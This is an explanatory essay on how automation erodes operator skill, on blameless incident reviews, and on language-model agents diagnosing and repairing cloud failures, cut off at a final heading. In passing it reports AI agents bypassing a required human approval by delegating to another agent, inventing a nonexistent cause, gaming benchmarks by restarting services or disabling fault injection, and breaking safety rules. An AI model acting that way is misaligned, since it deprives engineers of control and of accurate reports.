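When automation fails, people have to take over, often at short notice. In October 2025, AWS engineers had to restore EC2's server manager without an established procedure. Automation can make people worse at taking over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed industrial plants and aircraft.

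### Bainbridge's argument

The core of the argument has five steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, which are mostly routine.
2. People keep the tasks that designers could not automate, such as dealing with unusual faults.
3. An unusual fault takes more skill than routine work, because the process is already behaving abnormally.
4. People need practice to keep this skill, and routine work used to provide it.
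5. Successful automation therefore leaves people badly prepared for the faults it can't handle.

Part of the skill is physical. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. Operators also need to know how the plant behaves, which they learn by trying things and seeing the results. To find out what the plant was doing at that moment, people who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift, which an on-call engineer woken by an alert can't do.

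Relying on someone to watch the automation and step in early is unreliable, because after about half an hour even a motivated person can't keep paying attention to a display on which little happens. Designers also tend to automate decisions that a computer makes faster and with more data, so the person watching can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

The first two steps fit cloud operations well, since software restarts most failed programs and engineers handle the rest. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) calls this the "leftover principle" and predicts that AI will strengthen it. Suppose six engineers share 240 incidents a year, of which 12 are hard. Each engineer handles 40, or about one every nine days. If automation handles 216 of the routine incidents, each engineer is left with 4 a year, 2 of them hard. Engineers then face as many hard incidents as before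 with a tenth of the practice.

How much it matters that automation handles the easy faults depends on how far practice on them helps engineers with hard ones, which Bainbridge did not measure. Repeatedly restarting a stuck server probably teaches an engineer little about metastable failures, though it does keep the engineer familiar with the dashboards and commands.

### Automation surprise

Taking over is also difficult when people don't know what the automation has been doing. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, studied pilots through simulator sessions, surveys and incident reports. They define an automation surprise as an action, or a failure to act, by the automatic flight system that surprises the crew. The misunderstanding begins before the surprise, for example when the system changes mode by itself. Crews seldom notice this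 on their displays and instead find out when the aircraft flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off, which may leave too little time to recover.

Automation surprises are most likely when a system acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the user's mental model of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Most of these surprises did no serious harm, which Woods and Sarter credit largely to the crews' expertise.

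Self-healing infrastructure, which automatically restarts programs, adds capacity or switches to backups, can easily meet all three conditions. Suppose a service has 100 copies and needs 85. A bug makes each copy run out of memory after 24 hours, and a restart takes 5 minutes. On average, fewer than one copy is down, so nobody notices. If traffic grows until the memory lasts only an hour, about 8 copies are down, which is still harmless. If the memory lasts only 20 minutes, 20 copies are down and the service is overloaded. The remaining copies then receive more traffic and fail even sooner. Bainbridge warned that automation can hide a fault in this way until it is out of control, and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously.

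*Making your Automation a Better Team Player* (Nolan, 2023) describes an example from the software company Grafana Labs. Engineers added a new cluster of programs to a system managed by Kubernetes. The new programs got medium priority by default, while those already serving customers had none. When space ran out, Kubernetes removed a production program to make room for a new one, which started a cascade that eventually removed every production program of that type. Kubernetes had followed its rules, but the engineers had not expected those rules to apply to a routine installation.

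### Skill forgotten, skill never learned and outdated knowledge

Suppose a company automates moving a database to another zone. An engineer who used to do this by hand may forget how, which is skill decay. A colleague who joins later never acquires the skill. A third engineer may still practise the procedure every month but not know that the automation now moves the database under different conditions. That engineer still has the skill but has an outdated mental model of the automation. Practice helps with decay, but the newcomer needs full training and the third engineer needs to be told what changed.

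The most direct evidence from software concerns whether people still have to take over from automation. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) describes a search of the VOID, a public collection of more than 10,000 software incident reports, for terms such as "automated", "load balancer" and "retry storm". The search found 459 reports, and closer reading reduced these to 189 incidents that involved automation. People had to intervene to resolve 75% of them, or about 142. This supports Bainbridge's second step for cloud operators, but only for incidents serious enough for a company to write up. The reports leave out faults that automation repaired unnoticed, and the figure doesn't show whether the people who intervened had lost any skill.

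Evidence that operators lose skills they rarely use comes from other fields, such as aviation. Airline pilots who rarely fly by hand seem to keep their physical control of the aircraft fairly well, but have more trouble with mental tasks such as navigating and recognising failed instruments. This is a concern for on-call engineers because their work is almost entirely mental.

Two studies of colonoscopy with AI that highlights possible growths on a screen had conflicting results. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomized, so a change in patients or season could explain some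 of the fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but this was no better than at the start once adjusted for differences between patients. The results don't rule out a moderate loss of skill, since the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. They also may not apply to cloud operators, because finding polyps on a screen is quite different from diagnosing a distributed system.

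### What programmers learn when AI does the work

Experiments on programming mostly study failure to learn a skill rather than loss of one. In January 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a randomized trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers. They wrote two features with a programming library they hadn't used before, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on debugging. The AI group finished the coding about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

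Quiz scores seemed to depend on how engineers used the assistant. Four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. But the engineers chose their own approach, and those who asked about concepts may have already been better at learning. They took the quiz right after the task, so it doesn't measure what anyone remembered months later.

Other studies, some of them larger, suggest the same thing but leave similar doubts. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who requested AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, but they may have been struggling already. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Signs that AI was replacing practice were associated with slower improvement, except among users on the rosters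 of elite competitions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that such evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale. The experiments that measure learning involve small groups, and the data on everyday AI use, which covers many people, doesn't record what they learn.

Some developers report that AI has expanded their abilities rather than eroded them. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, a hyperscale operator. About 37% said AI let them do work that had been beyond their reach, and some said they had learned new skills with it. The survey did not cover what they could do without AI.

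A missing skill can prolong an incident. Reed, who coordinates incidents at the financial company Chime, describes an example in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*. Engineers had to repair a service written in Go, a programming language they barely knew. They had AI translate the missing feature from Java and struggled to review the result. The new code caused a second incident, and Reed estimates that the detour made the first incident two or three times as long.

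None of these studies tested on-call engineers before and after automation took over their work. The best evidence about cloud operators is that their mental models can be incomplete or outdated, which led to surprises for engineers at Grafana Labs and in all three incidents discussed at the STELLA workshop. Evidence that their skills have decayed is mostly testimony. For example, The Register reported that Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, warned that heavy reliance on AI could erode operators' skills.

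### Automation as a team member

More than twenty years ago, Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues listed ten requirements for automation to work as a member of a team. The illustrative examples below do not come from their paper.

| Requirement | Example: a program that moves traffic out of a failing zone |
|---|---|
| Commit to the joint task and maintain a shared understanding of it | It reports at once if it can't finish the move |
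| Model the other members' intentions and difficulties | It detects that an engineer is already repairing the zone |
| Be predictable | It follows the same steps in drills and real outages |
| Be directable | An engineer can stop it halfway |
| Make its status and intentions obvious | It lists the next steps before taking them |
| Interpret signals from other members | It takes account of a maintenance notice |
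| Negotiate goals | It can propose a slower move to protect the other zones |
| Plan collaboratively | Engineers can reorder the steps |
| Help manage attention | It sends an alert only for urgent decisions |
| Limit the cost of coordination | It doesn't ask for approval server by server |

Ordinary software can behave predictably, take direction and show its status, but it is much harder to build software that recognises when a colleague is in trouble. Language models can read a team's messages and reply in words, but this doesn't make them good team members. In one case Reed describes, an engineer told an AI agent to ask before changing a phrase. The agent passed the job to a second agent and approved the change itself instead of asking the engineer. In another case, an AI tool interrupted an incident discussion to repeat that two people were away.

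Engineers who supervise many agents also run short of attention. Surfing Complexity's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* discusses a study by Anthropic of its own staff. At 250 words a minute, a member of its engineering and research staff would need 424 hours to read everything their agents produce in a week. Much of this output may not need reading, but someone has to decide which parts do. One engineer compared the agents to children who are as alarmed by an unopened juice box as by a bleeding finger. Infrastructure staff spend 29% of their time coordinating and managing agents.

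Anthropic is also hiring fewer junior engineers, because managers want people with good judgment who can work independently. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have. Fewer junior jobs would create the same problem for software, unless new engineers can develop that judgment by supervising agents. Anthropic's study is too recent to show whether they can.

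### Drills, manual work and visible intentions

Drills can replace some of the lost practice. In the example above, each engineer lost 36 incidents a year, so a monthly drill would replace a third of them. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and recommended teaching general strategies instead of responses to particular faults. Facebook's engineers used a general strategy like this in the 2021 outage, when they restored load gradually, as they had practised.

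Bainbridge also suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Engineers can't do this for work such as maintaining DynamoDB's DNS records, but they could fix some low-risk faults by hand, such as those in the comparison with automation suggested earlier. Manual work keeps engineers in practice with real systems, but it makes repairs slower and occasionally leads to mistakes.

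Rotating engineers through on-call duty and different teams gives them a broader view of the system, and Reed considers such a view typical of the best incident responders. But if twice as many people share the same number of incidents, each gets half the practice. Rotation therefore does more to broaden engineers' mental models than to keep their skills from decaying.

Showing engineers what automation plans to do mainly helps them keep their mental models up to date. Nolan recommends displaying past and planned actions in full and letting engineers suspend, cancel or start them. Terraform, a tool for configuring infrastructure, can list its planned changes before making them, but Slack's engineers missed a critical warning about a DNS change because Terraform did not show it. A display also does not give engineers practice at recovery, and they may stop reading it if the plans are nearly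 always right.

An AI's explanations may be safer than its recommendations. Reed cites an experiment in which nurses did 53% to 67% better with AI when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The AI's errors hurt performance less when it gave only an explanation. This result may not carry over to cloud engineers, though they also have to judge advice under time pressure.

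### Whether manual skill still matters

The opposing view is that people don't need to keep a skill if machines do the job better. Few programmers can still write assembly language, the low-level code that compilers now produce, and this has done little harm to software. *From 4 Hours to 8 Minutes with AI Agents* (Jausovec, 2025), a talk by an engineer at the software vendor Solo.io, advertises a thirtyfold cut in response time in its title. Bainbridge partly agreed, arguing that only an automatic response can be fast enough when a failure develops within seconds. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the plant.

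Suppose automation resolves 99 of 100 outages in 8 minutes instead of 4 hours, but the last one takes engineers 12 hours instead of 4 because they are out of practice. Total downtime falls from 400 hours to about 25. But if each of the 99 affects 0.1% of users and the last affects everyone, the harm rises from the equivalent of 4.4 hours of downtime for all users to 12. The value of manual skill therefore depends on how much of the harm comes from the few outages that automation can't handle. The operator can have both automation and skilled engineers, because automation saves more than 380 hours of response time on the 99 outages, and engineers could spend some of that time on practice.

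The case for manual skill will weaken if AI systems become better than people at handling unfamiliar failures too. Compilers are a poor precedent, because a compiler's output doesn't depend on the changing state of thousands of other services. An AI system may also run on the infrastructure it is supposed to repair, which would create another circular dependency. The operator would then need either a separate copy of it or people who can restore service without it.

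## Incident reviews without blame

After an incident, engineers can find out where their mental models were wrong, usually by writing a postmortem, an analysis of what happened, what harm it did, why it happened and what the company will change. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines a blameless postmortem as one in which the writers look for causes without accusing any person or team. They assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. Software companies took the idea from healthcare and aviation.

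Engineers are still accountable in a blameless review. They have to explain what they did, and somebody has to answer for each repair. At Amazon, according to a manager's notes titled *How AWS SDM Dive Deep (5)*, nobody may name the engineer involved, and the team's manager usually presents the case to large audiences. A company can also blame people without punishing them, for example if the reviewers decide that an engineer was careless and look no further. Slides in *Re-architecting tomorrow's internet for "survivability"* (Alderson, Allspaw and Woods, 2023) list this difference between "blameless" and "sanctionless" reviews among the themes of the STELLA workshop.

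### Why people withhold what they know

The best-known case for blameless reviews in software is a 2012 post by John Allspaw, then an engineering leader at Etsy, which he later republished on Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. Engineers who contributed to an outage know things that logs don't record, such as what they expected a command to do. If they fear punishment, they keep these details to themselves. Managers then know less about how people really work, and other engineers don't hear about the danger. This makes another outage more likely, and if managers punish someone for that outage too, engineers disclose even less.

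Allspaw drew on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who gave the name "Bad Apple Theory" to the belief that a company can get rid of errors by getting rid of careless people. The argument against it is that people only do what makes sense to them at the time. In December 2025, Cloudflare's engineers turned off an internal testing tool and caused an outage. Calling this careless doesn't explain why it seemed safe, and another engineer in the same position would probably do the same. Cook adds in *How Complex Systems Fail* that people who know the outcome overestimate how obvious the warning signs were. Engineers constantly act without being sure of the result, and nobody investigates when things turn out well.

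This reasoning doesn't settle how far the protection should go, since sabotage also makes sense to the saboteur. Allspaw would have the engineers who do the work say where acceptable behaviour ends, because managers know less about the work. The evidence that fear silences engineers comes mostly from personal accounts. In a comment on Allspaw's post, one manager said that a team began to explore what had gone wrong only once the review stopped feeling like a witch hunt.

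### From the timeline to the repairs

Google's teams decide in advance which incidents need a postmortem. Typical triggers are any loss of data, an outage above a certain size, and a failure that monitoring missed. AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* also recommends reviewing near misses.

The reviewers first build a timeline. AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* advises starting with the event that set off the problem, not the first alert, and explaining any gap of more than 10 to 15 minutes. The people involved then describe what they did, saw, expected and assumed. At Etsy, they did this in a meeting and built the timeline as a group. The reviewers use these accounts to work out which conditions contributed to the incident and what to repair. Google wants every repair to have an owner, a priority, a tracking number and an end state that someone can check.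 Senior engineers review the draft before it circulates through the company. New engineers sometimes re-enact an old incident, which gives them some of the practice that automation has taken away.

In one of Google's examples, engineers were retiring a rack of machines that cached data close to users. The automation erased the rack's disks but failed at a later step, so they ran it again. This time the list of machines to erase was empty. A program treated the empty list as "no filter", and within minutes the automation erased every machine of this type worldwide. Google's main data centres took over the traffic, so users noticed only a slight delay during the two days of repairs.

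Google wrote a deliberately bad postmortem of this incident to show what to avoid. It blames named engineers and proposes to "make humans less error-prone". The real postmortem proposed limits on how many kinds of server a single operation could affect. Three years later a similar fault took out some of these machines again, but Google reports that the fixes made the second outage much smaller and slower. This is good evidence for the fixes, though Google chose the example. Other companies did not necessarily learn from the incident. Cloudflare's clean-up task failed in much the same way in February 2026, long after Google had published its account.

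### Amazon's Correction of Error

Amazon calls its process Correction of Error. AWS says it differs from a postmortem because it focuses on corrective action instead of only documenting failures. This overstates the difference, since Google also considers a postmortem ineffective if it doesn't lead to repairs.

The two companies differ more in how they look for causes. Google lets each team choose a method. Amazon uses the "five whys", in which engineers ask why the problem happened, then why that cause arose, and so on until they reach something they can fix. If an answer is human error, they have to ask why the error was possible. After an incident involving its AI coding tool Kiro, for example, Amazon blamed user error but also introduced mandatory peer review for access to production. Reviewers must also ask how the team could have halved the time it took to detect, diagnose and mitigate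 the incident. A review produces six to eight repairs on average, each with a due date.

### The dispute over root cause

Suppose an engineer means to set the timeout for an online shop's payments to 500 milliseconds but types 50. Payments usually take 40 milliseconds, so nothing fails until the midday peak, when they take 60 and time out. The shop's programs retry without limit, and the retries keep the payment service overloaded even after the engineer corrects the timeout. The outage lasts longer because somebody had silenced the alarm after a series of false alerts.

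A manager looking for someone to blame would tell the engineer to be more careful. With the five whys, the team would find that payments failed because the timeout was too short, that it was too short because of a typing error, and that the settings tool accepted the error because it doesn't check values. The team would add a check. Engineers who looked for all the contributing conditions would have more repairs to choose from:

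| Condition | Possible repair | What else the repair would help with |
|---|---|---|
| The tool accepted 50 | Reject very short timeouts | Other typing errors in this setting |
| Unlimited retries | Limit retries | Slow payments from any cause |
| Silenced alarm | Reduce false alerts | Any failure the alarm can detect |

Cook considers it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause. In his view, a serious failure takes several faults, none sufficient alone, and people single one out because they want something specific to blame. Allspaw agreed in Kitchen Soap's *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012). Defenders of root causes can reply that if every fault was necessary, removing any one would have prevented the outage, so it is reasonable to pick one that is easy to fix. Adding the check on timeouts might take only an afternoon, but it wouldn't help the next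 time payments are slow for another reason, so calling the missing check the root cause may lead the team to stop investigating too early.

In *Why I don't like "Correction of Error"* (Surfing Complexity, 2025), Hochstein objects to the idea of error itself. Systems that are running well are full of undetected defects, so a defect alone can't explain an outage. Before changing a procedure, reviewers should also consider how often it has worked. If the shop required two approvals for every change to a timeout, engineers might start approving each other's changes without reading them. Cook likewise warns that repairs usually make a system more complex. For example, Cloudflare's February outage resulted from its own reliability programme.

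The two sides are closer in practice than in their arguments. AWS tells engineers to plan a repair for every answer in the five whys, not just the last, and now recommends looking for both root causes and contributing factors. According to a summary of a 2025 AWS talk, *The incident is over*, AWS engineers treat the whys as a branching tree. *AutoARTS* (Dogga, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that labelling each of Microsoft's Azure postmortems with one root cause failed to capture everything that had contributed to the incident.

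### Whether companies make the repairs

In *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution*, Pope and Sillito (2026) examined what happened to 1,362 actions proposed in 477 incident reports from 2015 to 2024 at Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia. About 30% of the actions had no link to recorded work, though engineers may have done some of them anyway. Of the 810 tasks that Pope and Sillito could follow, engineers had completed 72.6% and abandoned 10.9% by spring 2025, and the rest were still open. In a sample of other tasks, engineers had completed 61.6% and abandoned 19.9%, a difference largely due to more of those tasks being duplicates or invalid.

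Repairs after incidents were slower, however. The median repair task took 68 days to close, compared with 29 for other work, and a quarter took more than 447 days. These figures exclude tasks that were still open. Engineers finished the few most urgent repairs within about 12 hours, but priority otherwise made no measurable difference. Some repairs needed more investigation, some competed with other work, and some were forgotten. Wikimedia is much smaller than a hyperscale operator, but Uber took about as long to fix the weaknesses its chaos experiments found.

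Such a delay matters because some incidents recur quickly. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) covers a year of incidents at a Microsoft email service. Among those that recurred, 93.8% did so within 20 days, and one type came back 11 times in 15 days. The figures don't show what share of all incidents recurred. At Wikimedia's pace, the typical repair would arrive too late to prevent such quick repeats, so engineers also need a quick temporary fix. The Microsoft figures don't necessarily contradict Cook's argument that an identical accident is extremely unlikely because the underlying faults keep changing. He was writing about catastrophes, and the figures probably include many smaller faults.

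Most of the repairs at Wikimedia were small. More than half of the code changes were to server configuration, where the median change was six lines and the most common targets included monitoring and alerts. The size of a change is a poor guide to its value, since a limit on retries may take only six lines. But a company may not learn broader lessons from a long list of small repairs. A deadline can make this worse, because a team with two weeks will choose what it can finish in that time. When similar incidents keep happening, Google recommends bringing together the people who reviewed each one to look for a deeper problem.

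Pope and Sillito did not check whether the repairs reached the live system or prevented any outages. Google says "with confidence" that its postmortems have led to fewer outages, but publishes no comparison to support this.

### Why average repair time is a poor measure

Many companies judge their progress by the mean time to resolve an incident, known as MTTR. Suppose a team has nine incidents of 20 minutes and one of 20 hours in a quarter. The mean is 138 minutes. In the next quarter the team resolves both kinds of incident 10% faster but happens to have eight short ones and two long ones. The mean rises to about 230 minutes, although the team has improved.

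Nash showed this in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* with real incident durations from the VOID, the public collection of incident reports. He simulated a product that shortened every incident by 10% and compared average durations with and without it. For most companies, the averages often showed no improvement or far more than 10%. They were more accurate for one company with thousands of incidents, but still sometimes wrong. Davidovič had earlier run simulations at Google and, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, also concluded that such averages are poorly suited to making decisions or tracking trends.

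The durations are also uncertain, since people disagree about when an incident began and ended. Sources differ by about six hours on the length of the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026. Verica, which started the VOID, also found no correlation between an incident's length and its severity.

Nash suggests recording how many people and teams an incident involved, how many near misses engineers noticed, and how many people chose to attend the review. These numbers can show how demanding an incident was and whether anyone cares about the reviews, but not whether the system has become more reliable. Incident counts don't show that either. In *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, de Vesine and Luck warn that raw counts create perverse incentives. A team can easily lower its count by reporting fewer incidents.

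### Public reports and the people harmed

Outsiders see only a small part of this work. AWS lists 18 public summaries of major failures from April 2011 to October 2025, little more than one a year. Public reports also have a different purpose from internal reviews. Google recommends sharing postmortems with customers to restore trust, which gives the writers a reason to stress what the company has fixed. Amazon's internal reviews record any contract or regulation the company failed to meet, and a company that expects lawsuits would hesitate to publish that.

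Research based on public reports has the same gaps. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) collects 950 reports from five cloud systems, including Google Cloud and Azure, and lists 911 root causes. That is less than one per report, but most of the outages may still have had several causes, of which the companies named or the researchers recorded only one.

Blameless reviews also do not settle who is accountable to people outside the company. Allspaw argued that engineers remain "on the hook" for making Etsy safer, but that is a duty to their employer and its future users. It does not help the patients whose doctors could not tell them about changes to their medication during the Microsoft outage. DeVita (2023), in *Reckoning With the Harm We Do*, draws on restorative justice, which starts from who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to provide it. A company can protect its engineers from punishment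 and still compensate the people it harmed. Its managers, who decide how much to spend on spare capacity and repairs, are better placed to answer for an outage than the engineer who typed the command.

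## Machine learning and language models in incident response

Companies also feed records of old incidents to software that helps with new ones. AIOps means using machine learning, including language models, for this work. It covers detecting problems, grouping the alerts that belong to one incident, diagnosing the cause and repairing the fault.

### Detection and false alarms

The simplest detector is an alert with a fixed threshold. It works badly for measures that vary over the day, because 600 requests a second may be normal at 4 a.m. and alarming at noon. A machine-learning detector learns the usual pattern from past data, predicts the next value and raises an alarm when the actual value is too far from the prediction.

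Because real faults are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 check in 10,000 involves a real fault, and a detector catches 99% of faults but raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy checks. In a million checks, it would catch 99 of the 100 faults and raise about 9,999 false alarms. About 1% of its alarms would be real, and catching the last fault would barely change that share. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

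Operators can wait for two alarms in a row before responding. This would reduce false alarms to the required 0.01% of healthy checks if they were independent, but a public holiday can make traffic look abnormal all day, so the second alarm often adds little evidence of a fault. Waiting also delays the response to real faults. Operators can also look where faults are more common, as Microsoft's Gandalf does by focusing on recent rollouts.

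Benchmarks for AI agents rarely test for false alarms. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 benchmarks, of which only ORCA-bench fully covers cases in which nothing is wrong. ORCA-bench has 195 such cases and 884 incidents, so a model that always reports a fault would be right about 82% of the time on the benchmark but almost always wrong in production.

### Grouping alerts

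If 40 services need one database and it fails, engineers may get 40 alerts. Software can group alerts that begin at about the same time, have similar text or come from services that call one another. It can use traces to find which services do so. Grouping too few alerts wakes up many teams for one fault, but if the software groups alerts from separate faults, engineers may repair one and close the incident while another continues.

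In one problem from *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 90 incidents, two faults occur at once. One stops a monitoring program from starting, which users don't notice. The other is a wrong port number that makes users' requests fail. An agent has to separate the two faults and deal with the port first. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) scores how agents group faults into incidents by matching each fault with at most one incident that the agent reports, so an agent that merges two faults gets credit for only one.

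### Diagnosis: from ranked suspects to agents

Older diagnostic software ranks services by how likely they are to be at fault. Suppose service A calls B, B calls C, and C's slow disk delays all three. A correlation-based method compares each service's delays with those that users experience, and may put A first because it is closest to the users. A method that uses the call graph follows the slow calls from A to B to C and puts C first, because nothing that C calls is slow. But if C is slow because another program is using the same disk, the call graph won't show that program. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods, including those based on causal inference or trained models, return a ranking without the reasoning behind it.

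Language models made it possible to use written records too. The 2023 study of Microsoft's email service introduced RCACopilot, which first runs queries that engineers have prepared for the type of alert. A language model summarises the results, a search finds similar past incidents, and the model uses both to assign a category of cause and explain the choice. The category was correct in up to 76.6% of cases. The method relies on precedents, which suits that service because many of its incidents recurred within days. It would probably have helped less with surprises such as those discussed at the STELLA workshop.

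In 2024, Meta described a system that looks for the code change behind an incident. Simple rules, such as checking which team owns the code, first narrow thousands of recent changes to a few hundred. A language model then reads 20 changes at a time and picks the five most likely causes from each group. It repeats this with the changes it picked until five remain. In tests on past incidents, those five included the actual cause 42% of the time.

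In both systems, engineers decided in advance what data the model would receive. An agent instead runs a query, reads the result and decides what to query next. In *OpenRCA*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an agent with two parts. A controller decides what to examine, and an executor writes and runs Python code to extract it, so the language model never has to read gigabytes of raw data.

### Two investigations

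One successful investigation comes from Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), a benchmark of recorded incidents in systems that run on Kubernetes. Users of a demonstration shop were getting errors. The agent, which could search the recorded data with typed commands, took four steps:

1. It read the alerts to find out when the incident began.
2. It searched the traces and logs from that period, which showed that requests to the shop's front end were failing.
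3. It used a map of the system to identify the affected services.
4. It read their configuration and found a network policy that blocked all of the front end's ports.

The agent named this policy as the cause, which was correct.

An agent in one of Clark and colleagues' tests began just as sensibly but failed. A bad setting made every program reclaim memory far too often, and a limit on processor time kept the programs from catching up, so the system was stuck in a metastable failure. The agent saw in the traces that the front end waited about 300 milliseconds for another service, whose own work took only microseconds. It correctly concluded that the delay arose outside that work, but then reported that a network rule was adding 150 milliseconds in each direction. No such rule existed. Engineers mostly use rules like this for testing, so the agent may have guessed that it was in a test. It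 never looked at the memory setting, and it proposed changing the nonexistent rule when restarting the programs could have ended the failure.

### Benchmarks and scores

The most direct way to test diagnosis is to give a model recorded data from a failure whose cause is known. The OpenRCA benchmark does this with 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online market. Xu and colleagues started with 1,753 records, reduced the larger sets, and had three engineers remove cases whose cause they could not confirm from the data. The model must identify the component at fault, the time the failure started, the reason, or a combination of these, and every part of its answer must be right. It gets a list of all possible components and reasons, which engineers don't have in a real incident.

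ITBench-AA has 59 recorded incidents, some of which testers caused deliberately. A model that misses any cause of an incident scores zero for it. If the model names every cause, its score is the share of its answers that are correct, which penalises listing every possible cause. For example, if a policy caused the incident and the model names both that policy and an unrelated program, it scores 50%.

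Other benchmarks run a live system, inject faults and let the agent make repairs. According to *RIVA* (2026), Microsoft's AIOpsLab starts a set of services, generates traffic and tests detection, localization, diagnosis and repair. SREGym requires both a correct diagnosis and a working repair. Some of its faults are in hardware or the operating system, and it can add minor, unrelated disturbances. Incident-Arena, by Fu and colleagues, has 20 tasks and scores only the repair.

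The table gives the best results, including those on three public scoreboards: LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* and Microsoft's *Leaderboard* for AIOpsLab.

| Benchmark | Task | Best score | Model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | Diagnosis | 34.9% | Claude Opus 4.6 | LLM Stats |
| ITBench-AA | Diagnosis | 56.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol | Artificial Analysis |
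| AIOpsLab | Average of four tasks | 78.8% | GPT-4 | Microsoft |
| SREGym | Diagnosis and repair | 60.7% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Clark and colleagues |
| Incident-Arena | Repair | about 64% | GPT-6 Astra | Fu and colleagues |

Scores have risen quickly. The best model on OpenRCA in 2025, Claude 3.5, solved 11.3% of cases. On ITBench-AA, the top score rose from 47% in May 2026 to 56.2% in November. Agents initially resolved 11.4% of the reliability incidents in the original benchmark, introduced in Jha's *ITBench* (2025), but it also tested repairs, so its scores aren't comparable with those on ITBench-AA. The OpenRCA and AIOpsLab scoreboards include few recent models, and today's best would probably score higher.

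The difficulty of the faults affects scores at least as much as the choice of model. On Edge Delta's *RCA Bench*, a test by a company that sells monitoring software, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both have perfect scores. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) warns that oversimplified tests may make diagnostic methods look better than they are. Stratus, an agent built for operations, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to repair 83.3% of the 34 problems that SREGym includes from AIOpsLab and ITBench. Its combined score for diagnosis and repair was 63.7% on these older problems but 17.9% on 13 problems with new kinds of failure. When a disk returned errors, for example, no agent suggested checking the disk. Each agent had only 39 runs on these 13 problems, so the exact figures are uncertain. One agent scored higher on them with extra disturbances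 than without.

Some scores also reward the wrong behaviour. Clark and colleagues report that a program that just keeps restarting things could pass 8 of 18 repair problems in ITBench, because the restarts clear the alert without removing the fault. In both ITBench and AIOpsLab, an agent could find and turn off the program injecting the fault.

An operator can't simply choose the agent with the highest benchmark score. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) audited three families of benchmarks covering 11 systems, and they warn that the overall winner may not be the best choice for a particular system. The test systems are also tiny compared with a hyperscale operator's. One of the applications in Incident-Arena has 45 services, while Meta had 18,500. *CloudIR-Bench* uses incidents from real clouds, but it gives models only the text of the reports, so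 they can't investigate.

### Repairs that don't last

Incident-Arena has the strictest test of a repair. After the agent says it has finished, traffic continues for three minutes and the service must stay within its normal limits. The testers also restart the affected service or trigger the fault again, and check that the agent has not damaged data or changed anything outside its task. In 3,000 runs with ten models, agents passed about 35% of the time.

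Agents took every action in the reference solution in 55% of runs, but 41% of those runs failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service recovered, often because it had removed the fault but not the backlog or damaged records that the fault had left behind. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule. Some agents set the size of a connection pool correctly and then raised it too far. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, the success rate rose only from 39.2% to 43.8%, which could be chance, while the cost more than doubled.

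An agent can also repair a system without understanding it. In Clark and colleagues' tests, depending on the agent, repairs succeeded in 68% to 89% of runs with a correct diagnosis and in 22% to 62% of runs with a wrong one. Some agents noticed that the failure continued and tried something else, while others recognised a symptom and applied a familiar remedy. A successful repair helps users even if the diagnosis is wrong, but the agent's report may then mislead engineers about the cause of the failure.

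Few of these studies include people. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of problems and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, and the result covers only databases.

### What large operators report

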